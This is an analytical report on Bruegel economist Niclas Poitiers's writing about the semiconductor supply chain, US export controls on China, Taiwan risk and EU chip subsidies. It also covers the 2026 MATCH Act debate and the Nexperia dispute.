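# Niclas Poitiers on semiconductor supply chains, export controls and EU economic security

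## Who Poitiers is and how he describes the chip supply chain

Niclas Poitiers is a German economist at Bruegel, an economic policy think tank in Brussels. Since 2021 he has written about which firms and countries make semiconductors, how governments use that position against one another, and what the European Union should do about it. Bruegel's current profile lists his fields as international trade, global value chains and industrial policy. He joined as a research fellow in September 2019, according to an earlier Bruegel profile, and holds a doctorate in economics from the University of Barcelona. His main works on semiconductors are all co-authored. He wrote *A new direction for the European Union's half-hearted semiconductor strategy* (2021) and *Fishing for Chips* (2022), an assessment of the EU's plan to subsidise chip factories, with Pauline Weil. *Instruments of economic security*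 (2024), written with Conor McCaffrey, covers how the EU can answer economic pressure from other states, and *From strategy to doctrine* (2025), written with Ignacio García Bercero, takes that subject further. The most recent is *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* (2026), written with Tillman Schenk.

A chip is a piece of semiconductor material, usually silicon, that carries an electronic circuit. Most chips either process data (logic) or store it (memory). The industry classifies its manufacturing processes by "node", a figure in nanometres. A smaller figure means a newer and denser process, though the figure no longer corresponds to any physical dimension. Leading-edge chips, now roughly 7nm and below, run phones and AI data centres. Mature chips, at 28nm and above, go mostly into cars and machinery.

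### From design to finished chip

Poitiers and Weil divide production into design, fabrication and assembly, with suppliers of software, materials and machines feeding into all of them.

Designers decide what a chip should do, which components it needs and how to lay them out. They use specialised software that simulates the circuit before anyone makes it. American firms such as Qualcomm, Broadcom, Nvidia and AMD lead in design, and the software comes almost entirely from three suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which accompanies a proposal to revise the EU's chip law, puts the three suppliers' combined share of the world market in 2024 above 75%. Poitiers and Weil counted all three as American in both papers, but Mentor now trades as Siemens EDA under its German owner. US export rules could still apply to its tools, because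 they rest largely on US-origin intellectual property.

Fabrication turns the design into a physical chip. *Semiconductors in the EU* (Cerutti and Nardo, 2023) describes it as a repeated cycle. A factory, or fab, deposits a thin film on a silicon wafer, coats it with a light-sensitive layer, shines light through a mask that carries the circuit pattern, and etches the pattern into the film or implants atoms in it. The fab then cleans the wafer and repeats the cycle for each layer, with up to a dozen layers in the most complex chips. Making one chip takes thousands of processing steps, about 300 inputs and more than 50 classes of precision equipment.

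Europe matters most as a supplier of that equipment. Printing the finest patterns requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells machines that can do it. ASML buys critical components from the German firms Zeiss and Trumpf. Belgium has imec, which Poitiers and Weil call the world's leading chip research centre. But Europe's strength in equipment is narrow. The Commission puts EU suppliers' share of the market for lithography machines at about 92%, but their share of the wider market for wafer-fabrication equipment (presumably counted without lithography) is in single digits. US firms hold about 40% of that wider market, Japanese firms 28% and Korean firms 24%. Japanese companies also supply around 90% of the light-sensitive coatings that ASML's machines need to print patterns.

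The last step is assembly. Workers and machines cut the wafer into separate chips, test them, wire them up and seal them in protective packages. This step needs more labour than the others and earns thinner margins. Taiwan's ASE Group leads, and Chinese firms such as JCET have gained ground.

Some companies, such as Intel, both design and fabricate chips. These integrated manufacturers made nearly 70% of the world's chips in 2020, down from nearly 90% in 2002. The alternative is the foundry model, in which a firm without factories designs the chip and pays a foundry to make it. Apple and Nvidia work this way, and so did Huawei until US sanctions cut it off. The largest foundry is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Samsung of South Korea makes its own chips and also takes orders from others. Poitiers and Weil note that one reason technology companies prefer a standalone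 foundry is that an integrated manufacturer may also be a competitor.

Their market shares date from 2019 and 2020. The newer figures beside them in the table come from the Commission and from Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026).

| Step | Shares in Poitiers and Weil | Newer figures |
|---|---|---|
| Design, foundry model | US 65%, Taiwan 17%, China 15%, Europe 2% (2019) | European Commission: US vendors sold 96% of the AI chips bought in the EU (2024) |
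| Fabrication, foundry revenue | TSMC 55%, Samsung 16%, SMIC of China 4% (end of 2020) | Counterpoint Research: TSMC 75%, Samsung 6%, SMIC 5% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Assembly | Taiwan 53%, China 19%, US 13% (2019) | European Commission: China and Taiwan have 58% of outsourced assembly sites, Southeast Asia 12.5% (2025) |

The foundry row is the important one, and the only one that compares roughly like with like. The new assembly figure counts sites, while the old one measured firms' market shares by headquarters. TrendForce, a second data firm, reports nearly the same foundry result in *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), with TSMC at 72.5% in the second quarter. The concentration that worried Poitiers and Weil in 2021 has grown by close to 20 percentage points.

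In 2021 they described TSMC and Samsung as the only firms able to make cutting-edge chips, with Intel a generation behind. But Intel and Samsung both had 2nm devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Three companies can now make cutting-edge chips, yet the orders have gone overwhelmingly to TSMC. Counterpoint Research attributes TSMC's gains to AI demand and says Samsung must improve its yield, the proportion of usable chips on each wafer, to win advanced orders.

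### Why so few firms make the chips

In 2021 Poitiers and Weil called foundries the industry's main chokepoint and attributed this mainly to cost. TSMC planned to invest $28 billion that year, and Samsung had spent over $93 billion between 2017 and 2020. A new foundry takes about two years to build and at least four more to break even, and the builder needs contracts with design firms before construction starts. The established foundries GlobalFoundries (US) and UMC (Taiwan) stopped pursuing smaller nodes in 2018. Costs have risen since. Poitiers and Weil put the cost of a high-end foundry at more than $10 billion in 2022, while the Commission now cites $20 to 30 billion. With such high fixed costs, a plant is profitable only if it runs near full capacity, which favours companies that already have customers.

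Poitiers's later work gives more weight to knowledge. Writing for Bruegel in 2026, he and Schenk point to tacit process knowledge, which engineers acquire by running a production line and cannot fully write down. Few people in the world have it, and Taiwan and South Korea have little interest in sharing it. They also stress the dense network of suppliers that has grown up around Asian fabs over decades. The Commission gives much the same explanation and adds that customers rarely switch, citing Intel's difficulties in winning foundry business. This emphasis on knowledge matters for policy because a subsidy can pay for a fab much more easily than it can provide the years of experience needed to run one.

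But governments did help create this knowledge. In the 1980s, Taiwan's government set out to establish advanced foundries and backed them with research centres, tax incentives and industrial clusters. Poitiers and Weil cite an OECD estimate that 21 large chip firms around the world received more than $50 billion in government support between 2014 and 2018. In their reading of the history, state support has been necessary for success in this industry but has never guaranteed it.

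### The shortage of 2020–2021

During the pandemic, demand for chips changed faster than chip factories could adjust. Carmakers cut their chip orders in 2020, and foundries gave the capacity to other customers. People in lockdown were buying computers and games consoles, cloud services were expanding, and Chinese firms were stockpiling chips because they feared new US export restrictions. When carmakers resumed production late that year, foundries put their main clients, the electronics companies, first. Cars accounted for only about 8% of chip sales. Foundries could not make up the shortfall quickly because a chip can take several months to make and a production line does not switch easily from one type to another. By April 2021, most of the world's major carmakers, including Volkswagen and Renault, had stopped or reduced production.

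The chip shortage hurt Europe more than most regions because its car industry employs around 6% of workers and produces over 7% of GDP. The Commission cites an estimate by the insurer Allianz that the shortage cost the European car sector more than €100 billion in 2021 and 2022.

All types of chips ran short, but Poitiers and Weil pointed out in 2022 that a lack of mature chips stopped European car plants. That makes the episode weak evidence for subsidising leading-edge factories. They also wrote that export restrictions had not caused the shortage. This is fair if it refers to actual bans on supplies to Europe, but their account from the year before lists Chinese fear of export bans among the causes.

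They saw the shortage as part of a longer pattern of boom and bust. Since 1990 chip sales had fallen every four or five years, usually for 12 to 15 months. In 2022 they warned that the rush to build could end in overcapacity, and noted that prices were already dropping in some segments, such as memory chips. But since 2025 AI data centres have bought so much memory that the Commission reports a severe shortage, which it expects to last until at least 2027. Europe has no significant memory production.

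### Taiwan

Poitiers and Weil discussed Taiwan separately in 2021 because the world's dependence on TSMC also makes it dependent on one island. One ordinary risk is drought, since chipmaking uses a great deal of water and Taiwan relies on a rainy season to fill its reservoirs. After an unusually dry winter and spring in 2020–2021, the government cut water supplies to some companies. Nobody expected the drought to stop TSMC, but Poitiers and Weil thought this kind of exposure was a reasonable argument for making chips in more places.

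The larger risk is political, because China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and has never renounced the use of force. Taiwan also depends on its chip industry. TSMC made up a third of the value of Taiwan's stock market, and semiconductor revenue was equivalent to 15% of the island's GDP, which exposes Taiwan to pressure from any government that wants something from its chipmakers. But the industry also gives Taiwan bargaining power. In January 2021, during the chip shortage, Taiwan used TSMC as leverage when it asked Germany for help obtaining COVID-19 vaccines.

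Some observers argue that the world's need to keep TSMC's plants running protects Taiwan from invasion. Poitiers and Weil report this view without fully endorsing it, and add that TSMC's lead gives the United States and others an incentive to defend the island. China, also a major customer, bought more than a quarter of Taiwan's exports, and nearly 40% of those were semiconductors. Only a war could test the argument. It is also in tension with the case for diversification, because every advanced fab that opens in Arizona or Japan makes the plants in Taiwan slightly less indispensable. Poitiers and Weil respond that TSMC remains an asset to Taiwan as long as it stays ahead technically, wherever its factories are. The 2026 figures show that TSMC's hold on the market is stronger than when they wrote, which increases both the supposed protection and the damage if it fails. Maremonti (2026), in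 *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains*, still lists a crisis in the Taiwan Strait among the main external threats to European and Taiwanese supply.

### What Europe buys, what it makes and who decides

European industry buys few leading-edge chips. Its demand comes mainly from cars and industrial equipment, and the volumes are small. The world bought 75 million cars in 2019, compared with 1.5 billion smartphones. Cerutti and Nardo put Europe's share of global chip sales that year at 10% when counted by the device maker's headquarters or the place of assembly, but at 20% when counted by where the final buyers live. The difference is chips that reach Europeans inside finished devices such as phones and laptops. Poitiers and Weil left these aside in 2021 because they saw no risk of Europe running short of finished electronics, only of chips for its own factories. Much of their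 case depends on that judgement, and the Commission now takes a different view, at least for AI hardware, where it finds Europe's overdependence "most striking".

Europe's position in chip production is less open to argument. Poitiers and Weil put its share of world capacity in 2021 at about 10%, nearly all of it well behind the frontier, and at zero for the most advanced chips. The one exception today is Intel's plant in Leixlip, Ireland, which makes 3nm-class chips, one generation behind the newest, and only for Intel itself. No foundry in the EU will make leading-edge chips to another firm's design. *The European Chips Act*, Lotito's 2026 review for the European Parliament's research service, reports a projection that EU capacity will grow by 38% by 2030 but that its world share will stay at about 8%, because other regions are also adding capacity.

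The EU's powers, like its industry, are uneven. The EU controls trade policy, so it negotiates and sets tariffs for all 27 members. National governments still largely control foreign and security policy. Responsibility for export controls is shared. An EU regulation harmonises the rules for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, but national authorities apply the rules and issue the licences. This is why the US government takes its requests about ASML's sales to China to the Dutch government. Responsibility for subsidies is also split, with the Commission deciding whether to allow state aid and national governments paying it. Of the €43 billion that the European Chips Act of 2023 was supposed to mobilise, the Commission controls €4.5 billion. National governments also decide whether to block foreign takeovers, and in 2021 only 18 of the 27 had any procedure for screening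 them.

Poitiers and Weil concluded in 2021 that the EU needed to centralise more of these decisions to protect its interests against China and the United States. Calcara and Doppen (2026) see the same weakness, warning that divergent national approaches to export controls and investment screening could fragment the single market and reduce Europe's collective leverage. Jarlebring (2026), in *Governing Economic Security*, thinks more central steering looks necessary but that member states are unlikely to grant the Commission the authority for it.

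## US export controls and who should decide Europe's

Europe's divided powers matter most in export controls. Member states issue the export licences, but since 2018 the United States has increasingly influenced what European chip firms may sell to China. American firms supplied only about 5% of China's chip imports, according to a figure Poitiers and Weil cited in 2021, so a ban on American chips alone would have achieved little. The US government therefore turned to extraterritorial controls, which bind foreign firms because their products contain or rely on US technology.

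### How Washington stopped TSMC's sales to Huawei

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, is the main example in the 2021 paper. Its subsidiary HiSilicon designed chips and had TSMC make them. Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer after Apple and accounted for more than $5 billion of its revenue in 2019. Because TSMC's production lines used US technology, the US government could end this trade between a Chinese buyer and a Taiwanese seller. In mid-May 2020 it restricted the supply of US-origin designs and equipment to Huawei and its affiliates, and TSMC stopped selling to Huawei that year. Most observers expected Huawei to halt production of several flagship products once it had used up its stock of chips.

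Poitiers and Weil cite the economist Chad Bown's view that TSMC could have bought the inputs from suppliers outside the United States but chose to comply. The company presumably valued its access to American tools and clients more than one large customer.

The paper is less clear about where the American leverage lay. In one passage Poitiers and Weil write that US control of chip-design software was the most effective weapon against HiSilicon. In another they write that TSMC relied on US inputs but HiSilicon did not. The difference matters for Europe because they recommend European investment in design and software to weaken US extraterritorial controls. That investment would help against US control of design software but not against controls that rely on the American machines in Taiwanese fabs.

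Poitiers and Weil explain the legal basis with a 25% rule, under which US law covers a foreign product sold to a Chinese firm if US know-how makes up at least a quarter of its value. A European machine worth €40 million would need American permission if it contained €10 million of US technology, but not if it contained €8 million. But in the Huawei case the US government used a different rule, the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with specified US technology or equipment, whatever the American share of their value. A manufacturer can get below the 25% threshold by replacing some American parts, but to escape the foreign direct product rule it has to remove the American tools from its production line.

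The US government also pressed allies to impose bans of their own, mainly to hold back SMIC, China's leading foundry. Washington barred American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research from selling SMIC certain equipment and persuaded ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron to stop sales as well. A US national commission on AI set out the aim in March 2021, saying that the United States should stay two generations ahead of China in chipmaking and that allies should control exports that would help China catch up.

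### What the controls cost Europe

China accounts for half of global chip sales, so a supplier that loses access to it loses the world's largest market. But the losses that Poitiers and Weil could document were small. The industry association SEMI counted $17 million in lost sales, a figure not specific to Europe, during the first two months of the Huawei restrictions. Worldwide chip sales that year were $433 billion.

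European executives and diplomats also complained in December 2020 that some American firms had received licences to go on selling to Huawei or SMIC while their European competitors were shut out. Samsung and Sony had also obtained licences for components unrelated to 5G. The complaint came from interested parties, and Poitiers and Weil do not say how many licences were granted. Still, it shows why Europeans distrust a system in which the US government both sets the rules and decides who is exempt.

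The largest figure in the paper comes from a 2021 study by Cerdeiro and colleagues on technological decoupling, the separation of countries' technology supply chains. In their worst scenario, the EU, South Korea and China lose about 4% of GDP. A large share of the value of high-tech exports is added in other countries, so cutting those links reduces productivity and innovation. The 4% figure is for a general break in technology trade, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of the Huawei and SMIC restrictions or of a ban on ASML's sales to China.

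### ASML, from 2018 to the MATCH Act

The US campaign to block ASML's sales to China began in 2018 and centred on EUV machines. In 2021 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell some equipment to SMIC, but not the most advanced. Poitiers and Weil expected that SMIC could build new fabs for 28nm chips, which carmakers use widely, but could not make chips below 14nm.

Poitiers and Schenk, writing for Bruegel in May 2026, point out that earlier export controls singled out companies, whereas the US rules of October 2022 explicitly aimed to constrain Chinese AI development. This broader aim also raises the question of whether to control older equipment, because a chipmaker without EUV can still print fairly fine patterns with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the previous generation, by exposing the same layer several times. The Netherlands began to require licences for ASML's most advanced DUV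 machines in September 2023 and for two older models a year later.

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, which members of both US parties introduced in April 2026, would go much further. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the original version would ban exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China and name five Chinese chip firms as restricted in the law itself. Allies could negotiate, but they would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, the US export-control agency would have to extend its jurisdiction to all allied chipmaking tools built with American technology, according to FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement by a Washington advocacy group.

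The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, writes that it then looked unlikely to become law until November, when new revelations about Nvidia chips smuggled to China strengthened the supporters of tight controls. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that negotiators had softened one provision, so that ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China instead of being banned from servicing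 them.

A few days later, the bill's passage was still uncertain. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego considered the bill too broad and thought it might be delayed until the next year if Congress could not amend it in time. The Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington that week to try to stop the bill.

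Poitiers and Schenk warned in May that the act would end ASML's lithography sales to China, which made up 33% of its total sales in 2025. That share has since fallen, and ASML told investors to expect about 20% in 2026, according to Faisal. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) still estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk. The servicing rule may matter as much to China as the sales ban, because it affects machines that Chinese fabs already own and have to keep running.

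### The American case and the European reply

The American argument begins with military power. The House committee's version of the bill, the U.S. Congress's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), opens with the finding that applications such as AI are transforming military affairs and that the United States and its allies lead in the underlying technologies. Few firms make the necessary tools, so keeping those tools from China is feasible if every supplier takes part. The Vandenberg Coalition, which also endorses the bill, complains in its *STATEMENT* that Dutch and Japanese companies can sell and service tools in China when American companies cannot. American toolmakers then lose the business and China still gets the machines. Representative John Moolenaar, a cosponsor quoted in Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America's chip making leadership*,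 says the bill would create a level playing field for American and allied toolmakers.

This complaint is hard to rebut on its own terms. If one supplier observes a control and its competitor does not, the control costs the compliant supplier money and achieves little. Europeans made the same complaint about US firms in 2020, so each side has accused the other's firms of profiting from exceptions.

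Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, replied for the EU on 30 November 2026, after a meeting of trade ministers at which Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch. "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," he said, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state agency report that draws on Politico. He added that European controls were effective and that there was no leakage. That does not answer the American objection, which is to the machines that Dutch rules allow ASML to sell, not to machines exported in breach of those rules.

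A better argument for a separate European policy is that the EU and the US want different things. The EU says it shares the US security goal, according to dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026). But Reiners argues that European capitals have no interest in undermining China's AI sector as such, and that Europe even benefits when Chinese models compete with American companies' closed models. On this view, the EU should decide for itself which technologies would threaten European security in Chinese hands, block exports of those and license the rest.

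American policy has also been changeable. Reiners notes that the White House would have discretion over how strictly to apply the MATCH Act, and President Trump has tried to shield Nvidia. The US government still allows sales of Nvidia's H200 AI chips to China case by case. A Dutch government that adopted the American rules could give up ASML's sales to support a policy that Washington was relaxing for its own firms. It would also bear much of the risk of Chinese retaliation.

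The European position is weak because the EU has not said which machines China should be denied. Šefčovič offered to deepen coordination with Washington "on an equal footing", but he has no power to license or refuse exports of those machines. Until European governments agree on a list, the practical alternative to American rules is whatever the Dutch government decides under pressure.

### Do controls hold China back or speed up substitution?

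Much of this dispute depends on how the controls affect Chinese chipmaking. If they keep China well behind, the security benefit may justify the lost sales. If they mainly push Chinese fabs to buy Chinese machines, ASML permanently loses those customers and the allies lose their leverage.

Poitiers and Weil have supported both halves of the argument. In 2021 they wrote that US restrictions were pushing Beijing to invest in self-reliance, and that SMIC was stockpiling equipment. In 2022 they judged that it would be "all but impossible in the foreseeable future" for China to catch up to the frontier without access to Western technology.

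China was trying to build its own chip industry before the US imposed export controls. In 2014 the government set aside 1 trillion renminbi, about $170 billion, to build national champions over ten years. In 2015 it set a target for Chinese companies to supply 70% of the country's chip demand by 2025. Progress was slow. Domestic production met 16% of demand in 2019, against a goal of 40% for 2020, and foreign-owned firms accounted for half of that production. So China would still have wanted self-sufficiency if the US had held back, but the controls did change the incentives of Chinese companies. Before 2020 a firm like Huawei could buy better chips from TSMC and had little commercial reason to help SMIC improve.

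In 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose main processor SMIC had made on a 7nm-class process without EUV machines. Poitiers and Weil had wrongly expected SMIC not to get below 14nm with the equipment that the Dutch government allowed it to buy.

They have been right that the frontier would keep moving. In 2021 they put SMIC's 14nm process two to three generations behind the leaders. The leaders have since reached 2nm, so even if SMIC had made no progress after 2023, it would be about three generations behind, roughly the same gap as in 2021. Its share of foundry revenue has barely risen since 2020, but that is better than it looks, because TSMC took so much of the market from others over the same period and SMIC's share is now almost level with Samsung's.

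Chinese demand for foreign AI chips also suggests that domestic substitutes are not yet good or plentiful enough. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers are bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China. Chinese AI companies have also rented advanced chips in data centres abroad, a practice the US Commerce Department has now moved to stop.

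This evidence only partly tests the 2022 judgment, which was about a China without Western technology. China was still buying a third of ASML's output by value in 2025, and SMIC relied on imported machines for its progress. Supporters of the MATCH Act can reasonably conclude that the remaining sales sustain China's progress. Opponents can reply that a full ban would give Chinese toolmakers a captive market. Which side is right depends on whether those toolmakers can produce a DUV machine fit for advanced chips, in quantity. If they can do so soon, the act would mainly deprive ASML of its Chinese market, but if they cannot, it could stall Chinese chipmaking for years.

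### What Poitiers wants Europe to do

Poitiers was at first hostile to European export controls. The draft European Chips Act of February 2022 included emergency powers for the Commission to buy chips on behalf of others during a shortage, require subsidised foundries to serve EU customers first, and curb exports from the EU, as it had done with vaccines during the pandemic. Poitiers and Weil objected that export curbs would set a beggar-thy-neighbour precedent in an industry where Europe depends on imports. They also doubted that the curbs would work, because manufacturers make advanced chips for particular customers and governments cannot simply redirect them. They thought the shortage would probably have been worse if governments had used such measures in 2021. They preferred to place any export controls within a broader trade strategy, possibly through the EU's planned instrument against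 economic coercion.

By December 2025 Poitiers was asking for more European coordination. He and García Bercero proposed an early-warning mechanism that would require a member state considering new export controls to notify the Commission and the other governments. They worried that the United States and China might answer each other's controls with new ones and press individual European countries to take sides. The mechanism would give the other governments time to react, but no say in the decision.

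In May 2026 Poitiers and Schenk considered moving export controls entirely to EU level. Any countermeasures would then come from the whole EU, and no single country would be so exposed to outside pressure. But they acknowledged two obstacles. Officials need intelligence held by national services to judge whether a buyer has military links, and they need to be close to the companies under review, which Brussels often is not. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation reflects this division by setting common rules and leaving decisions to member states.

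Their compromise is a hybrid modelled on the EU's regulation on screening foreign investment. Suppose the Dutch government were considering whether to stop ASML from selling a DUV machine to China. It would share information with the Commission and the other member states. Germany could explain what the decision would mean for Zeiss and Trumpf, and another government might know something about the Chinese buyer. The Commission could then give an opinion on a case that affects several countries, but the Dutch government would still make the decision.

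This would improve the information behind a decision, and might make it easier for a small country to tell the United States that it has partners to consult. But it gives up most of the advantage that Poitiers and Schenk saw in EU-level controls. The United States could still concentrate its pressure on the Dutch government, which would still sign the licence. The model is also an odd choice, because five months earlier García Bercero and Poitiers had described the Commission's role in investment screening as merely advisory and called for a stronger system.

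Poitiers's view of export curbs themselves has mostly not changed. The 2022 measures were meant to keep scarce chips in Europe during a shortage, while the later proposals concern who decides when Europe withholds technology from a rival for security reasons. He can oppose the first and favour coordination of the second without contradiction. His view of the United States did change. In 2022 he and Weil were reassured that "like-minded" partners controlled the key technologies and that sanctions did not target the EU. By December 2025 he and García Bercero were treating American coercion as a risk to plan for. Yet the hybrid is more modest than the centralisation that he and Weil had called necessary in 2021, when the threat from Washington looked smaller.

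## Should Europe make its own chips or make itself indispensable?

EU chip policy covers export controls and, at greater expense, Europe's own chip production. The Commission first addressed production with the European Chips Act, which it proposed in February 2022, during the chip shortage, and which took effect in September 2023.

### The 2023 Chips Act

The European Chips Act has three parts, which the EU calls pillars. The first funds research, including pilot lines, where companies can test a production process before building a factory for it. The second lets governments subsidise chip factories. The third set up the European Semiconductor Board, in which officials from the member states and the Commission monitor supply and coordinate the response to a crisis.

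The subsidy rule was the biggest change. EU law normally bans state aid, and the existing exemption for large cross-border projects covered only research and innovation with novel technology. A new Intel or TSMC fab in Germany would use a process already in use elsewhere, so it would not qualify. The Commission therefore created a "first-of-a-kind" rule that lets a government subsidise a plant if nothing like it exists in the EU, even if the technology is proven abroad.

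The act's main target is a 20% share of world production of advanced chips by 2030. When the European Commission announced the goal in 2021, it described this as doubling a 10% share, but Poitiers and Weil pointed out that 10% was Europe's share of all chips, not of advanced ones. Even doubling the overall share would be very hard because the market is growing so fast. *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), the Commission's proposal to replace the 2023 law, cites forecasts that world chip revenue will rise from $701 billion in 2025 to $1.6 trillion by 2030. On those forecasts, Europe would have to more than quadruple the value of its output to double its share.

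The Commission controls little of the headline €43 billion. The original proposal had only €3.3 billion coming from the EU budget, much of it already set aside for chip research. The EU budget contribution later rose to €4.5 billion. National governments and companies were supposed to provide the rest. Poitiers and Weil wrote in 2022 that it was unclear how the Commission had arrived at €43 billion.

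### The case for making chips in Europe

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technological sovereignty, wants companies to design and manufacture both AI chips and mature chips in Europe, according to Poitiers and Schenk. France, Poland, Austria and Lithuania have suggested that European plants could soon meet at least part of Europe's demand for advanced chips. Poitiers and Schenk call this self-sufficiency. The Commission prefers the term "technological sovereignty" and says it wants to stay open to trade.

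The argument for making chips in Europe is that it can be cut off from its suppliers, and that this has become more likely. The European Commission lists shortages and attempts at coercion since 2020, and warns that regions without chip design or manufacturing will depend on components "that others may restrict or condition". Europe gets almost all its chips below 5nm from the United States and Asia. Even if supply is never cut off, uncertainty about it is costly because manufacturers hold more stock and invest less. The Commission also fears that without its own factories, Europe will keep doing good research that other regions turn into products.

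The EU Institute for Security Studies and the French think tank Institut Montaigne published *The EU Semiconductor Geopolitical Risk Survey* in July 2026. Its respondents were pessimistic about Europe's chip supply up to 2031. Sterling reports in *Chinese and US risks mean EU chip sector faces a 'bleak future'* that the survey concludes Europe must act swiftly to shore up domestic supplies. The main threats the survey identifies are Chinese export controls on critical minerals, a war over Taiwan and dependence on US technology. According to The Next Web's *China and US risks leave Europe's chip sector facing a bleak future* (2026), worry about American leverage now almost equals worry about China's.

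These opinions do not all support building fabs. A leading-edge fab in Europe would help if war stopped production in Taiwan. But it would still need American machines, and it would not reduce China's control over minerals such as gallium.

### How Poitiers's alternative developed

In 2021 Poitiers and Weil said Europe should stay out of a subsidy war over fabs because it lacked the money to win. The United States was already paying companies to build outside East Asia, and Europe could "free ride" on the result. A fab in Arizona gives European buyers an alternative to Taiwan at American taxpayers' expense. They argued that European money should go to equipment, and to chip design and software, which need less capital. A design firm can specialise in chips for a single use, but a foundry's fixed costs are so high that it needs many kinds of customer.

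They saw that a US government might undermine this plan by putting American buyers first. To give Europe some leverage of its own, they proposed protecting firms such as ASML, Zeiss and Trumpf from foreign takeovers and technology transfers.

In 2022 Poitiers and Weil were mainly worried about waste. Governments in the US, China, Japan, South Korea and the EU had announced support worth an estimated $721 billion, or 0.9% of world GDP in 2020, and were competing for the factories of a handful of companies. The pair warned that this could produce too many fabs and some outright failures. Their example was Tsinghua Unigroup, a Chinese state-owned company that had defaulted on $3.6 billion of bonds by January 2021 despite enormous government support. In Bruegel's *Is the EU Chips Act the right approach?* (2022) they complained that the Commission had not said which market failure it was trying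 to correct. But they wrote that Europe needed more capacity in older chips to protect carmakers, and that it should reduce its reliance on China for those chips as well as on Taiwan for advanced ones.

Their concern about mature chips has held up better than their warning of overcapacity. Ebrahimi (2025), in *Securing European Chip R&D as Chinese Competition Intensifies*, describes how China's drive for self-sufficiency in these chips is pushing European suppliers out of a key market. This is also a problem for Poitiers's strategy, because mature chips are one of the European strengths he wants to build on.

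By May 2026 Poitiers and Schenk were calling the alternative "sovereignty through indispensability". Europe should hold inputs and capabilities that others cannot get elsewhere, and these would protect it in three ways:

- **A say in what others do.** The US can keep lithography machines from China only if the Dutch government cooperates.
- **A credible threat.** If another government cuts off supplies to Europe, Europe can do the same in return.
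- **Shared interest.** Countries that need European inputs have their own commercial reasons to keep Europe stable and supplied.

The claim about Dutch cooperation is weaker than it looks, since the MATCH Act is an attempt to do without Dutch consent. But the strategy is at least affordable, because it builds on companies that already lead their markets.

### What the subsidies achieved

By December 2025 the Commission had approved €13.75 billion (about $16 billion) of state aid for chip plants, according to Poitiers and Schenk. The US Commerce Department had awarded $33.7 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans by January 2025. That one department had wide discretion over the American money, whereas European aid depends on separate national decisions.

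Whether the EU missed its goal depends on what the €43 billion was meant to include. Poitiers and Schenk treat it as public money, in which case governments have approved about a third of it. But in 2022 Poitiers and Weil quoted the European Commission as promising €43 billion of public and private investment together. By that definition the EU has beaten its target, since the Commission now counts more than €52 billion of public and private commitments to production facilities. Neither total is much evidence of results, and the Commission concedes in its own evaluation that "sovereignty has not yet materially improved".

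Some of the aid fits Poitiers's advice quite well. The largest amount approved, €5 billion in 2024, was for a TSMC-led plant in Dresden. The plant will make chips several generations behind the most advanced, for use in cars and industry.

Intel's planned plant in Magdeburg was the flagship project for leading-edge chips, and the figures for it vary because the plan kept changing. In spring 2022 Intel announced up to €80 billion of investment across Europe. On 2 June Poitiers and Weil wrote that nobody had disclosed how much public support the plant might get. By July they wrote that Germany would pay €6.8 billion, or 40% of the plant's €17 billion cost. In 2023 Intel and the German government agreed on a larger project of more than €30 billion, with almost €10 billion in aid. Intel postponed it in 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025, before Germany had paid the subsidy. Intel's chief executive,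 Lip-Bu Tan, cited a lack of customer commitments.

Poitiers and Schenk see the Magdeburg cancellation as an example of what happens when a government subsidises supply without regard to demand. It is weaker evidence about European demand, because the plant would have needed customers worldwide, above all American chip designers, and Intel was struggling to win them for its American fabs too. The cancellation better supports the 2022 warning that public money may back a company that cannot fill its factory.

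### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in the Netherlands, makes simple, mature chips. According to Poitiers and Schenk, in summer 2025 it began transferring production know-how from the Netherlands to China and placed outsized orders with WingSkySemi, a struggling Chinese firm. The Dutch government froze Nexperia's assets, and a Dutch court removed its Chinese-appointed chief executive. China then blocked exports of Nexperia's chips to the EU. China could do this because Nexperia makes wafers in Hamburg but ships them to Dongguan, in southern China, to be cut and packaged. European carmakers panicked, and the Dutch government suspended its intervention.

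Poitiers and Schenk conclude that a fab in Europe does not protect its customers if another production step happens in China. MERICS, a German research institute on China, notes that STMicroelectronics, like Nexperia, does much of its packaging there.

A supporter of European production could instead conclude that Europe should add the missing step, packaging. It costs far less than leading-edge fabrication, and the Commission now wants to make it eligible for first-of-a-kind subsidies. But packaging went to Asia because it is cheaper there, so somebody would have to keep paying the difference.

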